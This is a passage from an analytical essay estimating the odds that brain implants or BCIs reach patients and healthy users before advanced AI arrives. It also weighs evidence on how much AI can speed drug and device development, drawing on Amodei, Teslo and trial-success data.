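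For strategies that need healthy users, let *q* be the chance that, after approval, a version with the required ability ever reaches healthy users, and let *M* be the median time this takes. The extra step is a second race:

P(healthy use first) = *p* × *A*/(*A* + *L*) × *q* × *A*/(*A* + *M*)

*A* appears twice because, under an exponential curve, if AI has not arrived by the day of approval, the median remaining wait is still *A*, however many years have passed. This assumption favors the technology, because AI that was three years away in 2026 would probably be less than three years away by 2030, even if it was running late.

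Some strategies also need time for the users to do their work. If the median wait for AI is *A* years, the chance that AI takes at least *y* more years is 2^(−*y*/*A*). Requiring ten years of alignment research after the first healthy users would multiply the result by about 0.1 if *A* is three, and by 0.71 if *A* is 20.

The record gives little basis for estimating *q*. None of the earlier neural implants has spread to healthy users, even though the first cochlear implant won US approval 42 years ago. The calculations below assume a 10% chance and a median of 10 years, which is probably generous for an implant that has to improve reasoning.

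A forecaster who estimates the probability of each step separately and multiplies the results may get too low a number, because success at one step makes the next more likely. For example, an implant that passes a pivotal trial with an unusually large benefit is more likely to attract healthy volunteers. The forecaster should therefore estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have gone well.

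### Worked example: an injectable implant shown in mice

In November 2025, the MIT group reported that white blood cells had carried its light-powered chips to inflamed areas of mouse brains. The group aims for a first human study within three years of that paper. The rates for treatments in general give a 17% chance of that, but they include many treatments that nobody was trying to develop, so a committed team should have better odds. If we assume an 80% chance of ever reaching a human study and keep the same five-year median, the three-year chance rises to 27%.

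The next table shows forecasts of what arrives first, counting from December 2026. It ignores the year that has passed since the paper, which makes little difference with lags this long. The first two rows use the general rates, and each later row changes one input in the approval calculation.

| Milestone and inputs | AI in 1 year (median) | AI in 3 years | AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human use: 50% ever, median lag 5 years | 8% | 19% | 40% |
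| Approval: 5% ever, median lag 10 years | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Chance of ever being approved 10% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Chance of ever being approved 2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Median lag 5 years | 0.8% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Median lag 20 years | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| A 20-year halt in AI development first | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.6% |

The 10% row suits someone who thinks the experiment is stronger evidence than an ordinary mouse result because it is unlikely to be due to luck. If a device that will succeed is twice as likely to produce such a result as one that will fail, the result raises the chance of approval from 5% to 9.5%.

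The 2% row or the 20-year lag would be equally reasonable, because the chips may need a new power source to work through a human skull.

In the last row, AI development stops for 20 years and then restarts with the wait shown in the column heading. Three-quarters of the devices that will ever win approval do so during the halt. Even then, the answer cannot exceed 5%, so a halt alone does little for a plan that depends on one unproven device.

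Once use by healthy people is included, the estimate is 0.03% if AI is three years away and 0.2% if it is 20 years away. Twenty independent projects of the same kind would raise the three-year figure to about 0.5%. These numbers are too small to take literally, because a forecaster is quite likely to have made a mistake that matters more than the calculation. They are still good evidence against making a plan for the next few years depend on the chips.

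The 19% figure for first human use looks more useful, because one strategy, teaching AI systems from brain data, may need only a few volunteers. But that strategy needs a device that records brain activity, and the mouse experiments showed only stimulation.

### Worked example: a BCI entering its pivotal trial

An implanted BCI at the stage Neuralink has just reached is much further along. This illustration uses a 60% chance of eventual US approval and a median wait of four years, though neither number comes from measured data on BCIs at this stage. The chance should be higher than the 29% that Sertkaya's team estimated for devices entering a feasibility study, because the devices that failed that study have dropped out. It should still be well below 100%, since brain stimulation for depression failed in two large trials after a promising start. NEO took less than two and a half years from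 its first patient to Chinese approval, and Argus II took six years from its first trial patient to US approval, so the four-year wait falls between the two.

| Inputs for US approval | AI in 1 year (median) | AI in 3 years | AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% ever, median wait 4 years | 12% | 26% | 50% |
| Chance of approval 30% | 6% | 13% | 25% |
| Chance of approval 80% | 16% | 34% | 67% |
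| Median wait 8 years | 7% | 16% | 43% |
| No approval possible for 2 years, then a median of 2 more | 5% | 23% | 51% |

The last row is more realistic than the first, because the company has to enrol patients, follow them and submit the results before the regulator can decide. The minimum delay hardly matters when AI is 20 years away, but it cuts the chance by more than half when AI is one year away. When AI timelines are very short, a forecaster should replace the simple formula with a schedule of the remaining steps.

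If advanced AI is three years away, this BCI is about 20 times as likely as the injectable implant to be approved before AI arrives, and 15 times as likely if AI is 20 years away. Most of the advantage comes from the BCI's higher chance of success, and the rest from its shorter wait. No single positive mouse study could justify a change anywhere near this large.

The approved BCI would let people with paralysis control a computer, but an AI strategy needs a BCI that gives healthy users a different ability. Under the same assumptions about healthy users as before, the chance that such a BCI reaches them before advanced AI arrives is 0.6% if advanced AI is three years away and 3.3% if it is 20 years away. If the users then need ten years for alignment research, the chances fall to 0.06% and 2.4%.

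A successful pivotal trial would change these estimates less than news coverage might suggest. Even if it raised the chance of approval from 60% to 100%, the result would be only about 1.7 times as large. Raising the chance of suitable use by healthy people from 10% to 30% would triple the result, but a trial in people with paralysis provides little evidence about that.

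## Could AI itself shorten the path from laboratory to patient?

The lags and success rates in these forecasts come from decades when researchers had little or no help from AI. If AI makes medical research much faster, the forecasts are too low. The size of the error depends on which stages AI can shorten, and on whether it does so before advanced AI arrives or only afterwards.

### Design

AI already speeds up the invention of new drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a protein to target and to design rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that this took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. That is only one drug, and companies are more likely to publicise their fastest projects than their slowest.

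Faster design helps less once a technology has shown good results in animals, because much of the design work is finished by then. The circulatronics chips already exist, for example, so AI could mainly help adapt them to a human skull.

The obvious use of AI in BCIs is in the decoder. Alexander and Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, credit advances in AI with helping to turn BCIs into a realistic clinical option. A better decoder extracts more information from the same electrodes, and a company can install it without another operation. But decoding was only one cause of the delay, and better decoders did not remove other obstacles, such as BrainGate's socket in the scalp.

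### Laboratory and animal tests

In their November 2026 review, Lin and Komperda argue that biological testing holds nanomedicine back more than making particles does. Automated laboratories can produce and measure a new particle in hours, but testing it on organoids (small clumps of human tissue grown in a dish) or on chips that imitate an organ takes one or two weeks. If a team needs one day to make a batch and 14 days to test it, making the batch instantly would shorten each cycle only from 15 days to 14.

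While it waits for slow results, the laboratory can make more particles and run quicker, cruder tests on them. This produces more candidates but doesn't make the slow results arrive sooner. Lin and Komperda found no system that automatically feeds results from human-relevant tissue into the next design, but they are proposing one, so they have a reason to stress the gap.

AI could also replace some experiments with predictions. All the nanomedicine models that Lin and Komperda compared were less accurate on validation data than on training data. Researchers have rarely tested such models on particles made after the prediction.

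Regulators have begun to accept less animal testing. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out required animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs, and some other medicines, replacing it partly with computer models and tests on human cells. This does little to speed up a new brain implant, which developers still need to test in large animals.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

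*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first count of trial outcomes for drugs from AI-focused companies. The table combines its results with details from *Redefining drug discovery* and BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals to show the uncertainty in such small samples.

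| Phase | What it mainly tests | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Industry average | Range compatible with the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and how the body handles the drug | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40% to 65% | 69% to 96% |
| 2 | Whether it helps patients | About 40%, apparently of 10 trials | 29% | 17% to 69% |

Jayatunga's team considers 40% about normal for phase 2, so whether AI has any advantage there depends partly on the choice of average.

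*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the pattern to what each phase tests. Phase 1 success depends mostly on the molecule, which AI has become good at designing, while phase 2 success depends on whether the chosen target matters in the disease, which AI has not yet made much easier to judge. Andreas Bender and colleagues, whose explanation is summarised in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, give AI less credit, arguing that most of these drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies report many of the results themselves and differ in what they call "AI-discovered".

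The count also reflects older AI. Rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2021, so the software used to develop it is at least five years old. Drugs designed with the AI of 2026 will take years to finish phase 2, so the present rates are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is due to rule on in early 2027. In phase 3 trials, symptom scores fell by at least 90% in 52% to 61% of patients, AJMC (2026) reports. This is a good result for patients but a poor test of whether AI can find new biology, because another drug with the same target won approval in 2022, as BioPharma Dive notes, and zasocitinib's inventors used physics simulations as well as machine learning.

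An AI-identified drug for ALS, the disease that has paralysed many BCI users, did not get past an early-stage trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks.

If the phase 1 advantage is real and success rates in later phases stay the same, it would raise a 5% chance of approval to between 7% and 11%. An implant would probably gain less, because implants seldom fail from the chemical problems that AI helps to avoid.

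### How much time AI could save

Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* estimates how much of a drug's development AI could remove. The publication belongs to insitro, a drug company founded by the AI researcher Daphne Koller. *Sources & Evidence* counts nine years from choosing a drug candidate to launching it.

| Stage | Months now | Months AI could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Tests required before human use | 12 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
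| Running the trials: opening sites, recruiting, cleaning data | 26 | 10.4 to 15.6 |
| Treating and following patients | 54 | 0 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 11.6 to 18.6 (11% to 17%) |

Half of the nine years is spent on treating patients and follow-up. The savings are assumed rather than measured, and if follow-up takes 40% of the time, the total saving rises to 15% to 23%. Koller's company works on understanding diseases, so it benefits if people think that chemistry and paperwork are the easy part. But its assumptions about paperwork are generous to AI. Companies that sell AI for trials often promise to shorten them by 30% to 50%, and Deep Phenotype assumes a similar or larger cut in administrative work.

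The design stage comes before these nine years. If every project also cut that stage from four and a half years to the 18 months that rentosertib took, the whole process would shrink from 13.5 years to a little over nine, or by about a third.

A larger speed-up runs into the same limit. Suppose an implant that works in mice is ten years from approval, with five years of design and animal work and five of trials and review. If AI cuts the first part by 80% and the second by 20%, the lag becomes

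5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 1 + 4 = 5 years.

Even if AI finished the design and animal work instantly, the lag would still be four years. If design and animal work took only two of the original ten years, which is more realistic for something that already works in animals, the same cuts would leave a lag of 6.8 years.

When the AI was assumed to be three years away, doubling the injectable implant's chance of eventual approval raised its chance of arriving first slightly more than halving its lag did. Choosing better things to test therefore helps slightly more than testing them faster. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) reports a similar result from a model of drug development he built with colleagues, in which improving success around phase 2 had the greatest effect. But much AI work focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, because data on binding are plentiful.

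Deep Phenotype describes how AstraZeneca raised the share of its drug candidates that got through phase 3 from 4% to 19%. The company checked more carefully that the drug's target mattered in the disease, that enough of the drug reached that target and that the trial enrolled suitable patients. If AI could improve success rates as much across a whole field, the improvement would matter more than any plausible saving in time.

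### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that can direct experiments as well as analyse data.

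He observes that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. The discoveries also tend to come late. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but no one turned it into a general editing tool for another 25 years. Many discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

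Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. A treatment that worked very well could take about a year from start to finish, as the covid-19 vaccines did. NEO's quick approval after a small trial partly supports this view.

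Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that a better drug is more likely to pass its trial but does not necessarily pass it sooner. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. A good rat model helps companies choose drugs, and 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because researchers need to observe enough fractures. They cost $500 million to $1 billion each, and only two drugs are now in late-stage development.

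Teslo attributes the forecast of one-year trials to Amodei's 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel supposes a year, while Amodei expects trials to be much faster "but not infinitely fast". Teslo's criticism still applies to the essay, which gives about a year per drug.

Which side of the dispute is right depends mostly on how quickly a benefit or harm becomes visible. A test can show within minutes whether a BCI can close a glove, but not whether it will still work in ten years. NEO's reported results stop at six months, and LINK's follow-up period is still unannounced. Trials of a cognitive implant would also have to show that a gain in reasoning lasts.

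Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. AI may help find such measurements, but regulators have to accept them, and Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials. Faster permission to start trials would also help. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been told, and industry leaders told Teslo that this gets drugs into patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

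Amodei and Koller may both be largely right, because he is describing a whole field and her company is describing one product. AI could produce ten times as many good treatments while each still took seven or eight years to reach patients. A planner who needs one particular implant by a deadline cares more about how long each treatment takes than about how many there are.

A large increase in new candidates could even lengthen the wait. Amodei told Patel he worries that the approval process will "get jammed up". If regulators and hospitals can handle 100 products a year and laboratories send them 150, the backlog after four years is 200 products, and a new product waits two years before anyone looks at it.

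Getting implants into wide use is also harder than Amodei's argument suggests. He points out that medicines usually come into use once they are developed. That is truer of pills than of cochlear implants, which most people who could benefit from them still don't have.

### Before or after advanced AI

Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI "the starting gun" for curing diseases. His powerful AI is at least as capable as the advanced AI that these plans have to beat, so his speed-up would begin after their deadline. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument without thinking an implant is more likely to arrive first. In the interview, he guessed that powerful AI would exist in one to three years, and by his figures most of the accelerated biology would come 5 to 10 years after that. He doubts that mind uploading would arrive even by then, which fits Shulman's view of brain emulation.

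The relevant speed-up comes from today's AI and any later systems that precede advanced AI. Suppose advanced AI arrives in exactly three years, and medical development runs at double speed in the third year. Those three years would then contain four years of ordinary progress. For a technology with a 5% chance of eventual approval and a median lag of ten years, this raises the chance of approval before advanced AI arrives from 0.9% to 1.2%.

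AI can also speed up AI research, which moves the deadline closer. In the simple race formula, the technology's chance of arriving before AI depends on the ratio of the two waits. With a ten-year lag and three years until AI, the technology arrives first in 23% of the cases in which it would ever arrive. If AI halves both waits, to five years and 18 months, the chance is still 23%. Today's AI helps a plan only if it speeds up medicine more than it speeds up AI research. That seems unlikely, because a programmer can see almost at once whether code runs, while a doctor may wait years to find out whether a patient is better.

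Many forecasts of advanced AI already assume that AI will speed up its own development, whereas historical medical lags reflect development without AI's help, so a forecaster should still shorten the lag somewhat. If advanced AI is three years away, the chance of approval before it arrives rises from 1.2% to 1.4% when the lag is cut by a quarter, from 10 years to 7.5.

A halt in AI development would make today's AI much more useful to these plans, because companies could keep using existing models in medicine without the deadline getting closer. During a 20-year halt, halving the lag from ten years to five would raise the share of eventual successes that arrive in time from 75% to 94%.

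### Signs that today's AI is enough

Shorter times from first human use to approval, especially for products that entered trials after 2024, would be much better evidence than faster design that today's AI can bring a large speed-up. Design is already getting faster, and that is compatible with the view that only advanced AI will bring a large speed-up. Roland's finding that drug development timelines lengthened in 2025 is evidence so far against today's AI being enough, though most of the drugs behind that figure were in development before current AI existed.

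Phase 2 success rates would also be informative, but only with many more trials. If the usual rate is 29% and AI has raised it to 40%, researchers would need about 140 completed trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the existing count includes about ten. Trials of new targets should carry the most weight. Phase 3 success for rentosertib would be stronger evidence than approval of zasocitinib, because AI chose rentosertib's target.

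If regulators accepted a few months of data plus a validated prediction of wear for several implants, in place of years of follow-up, forecasters should assume a much shorter lag than the historical one, even if advanced AI had not yet arrived.
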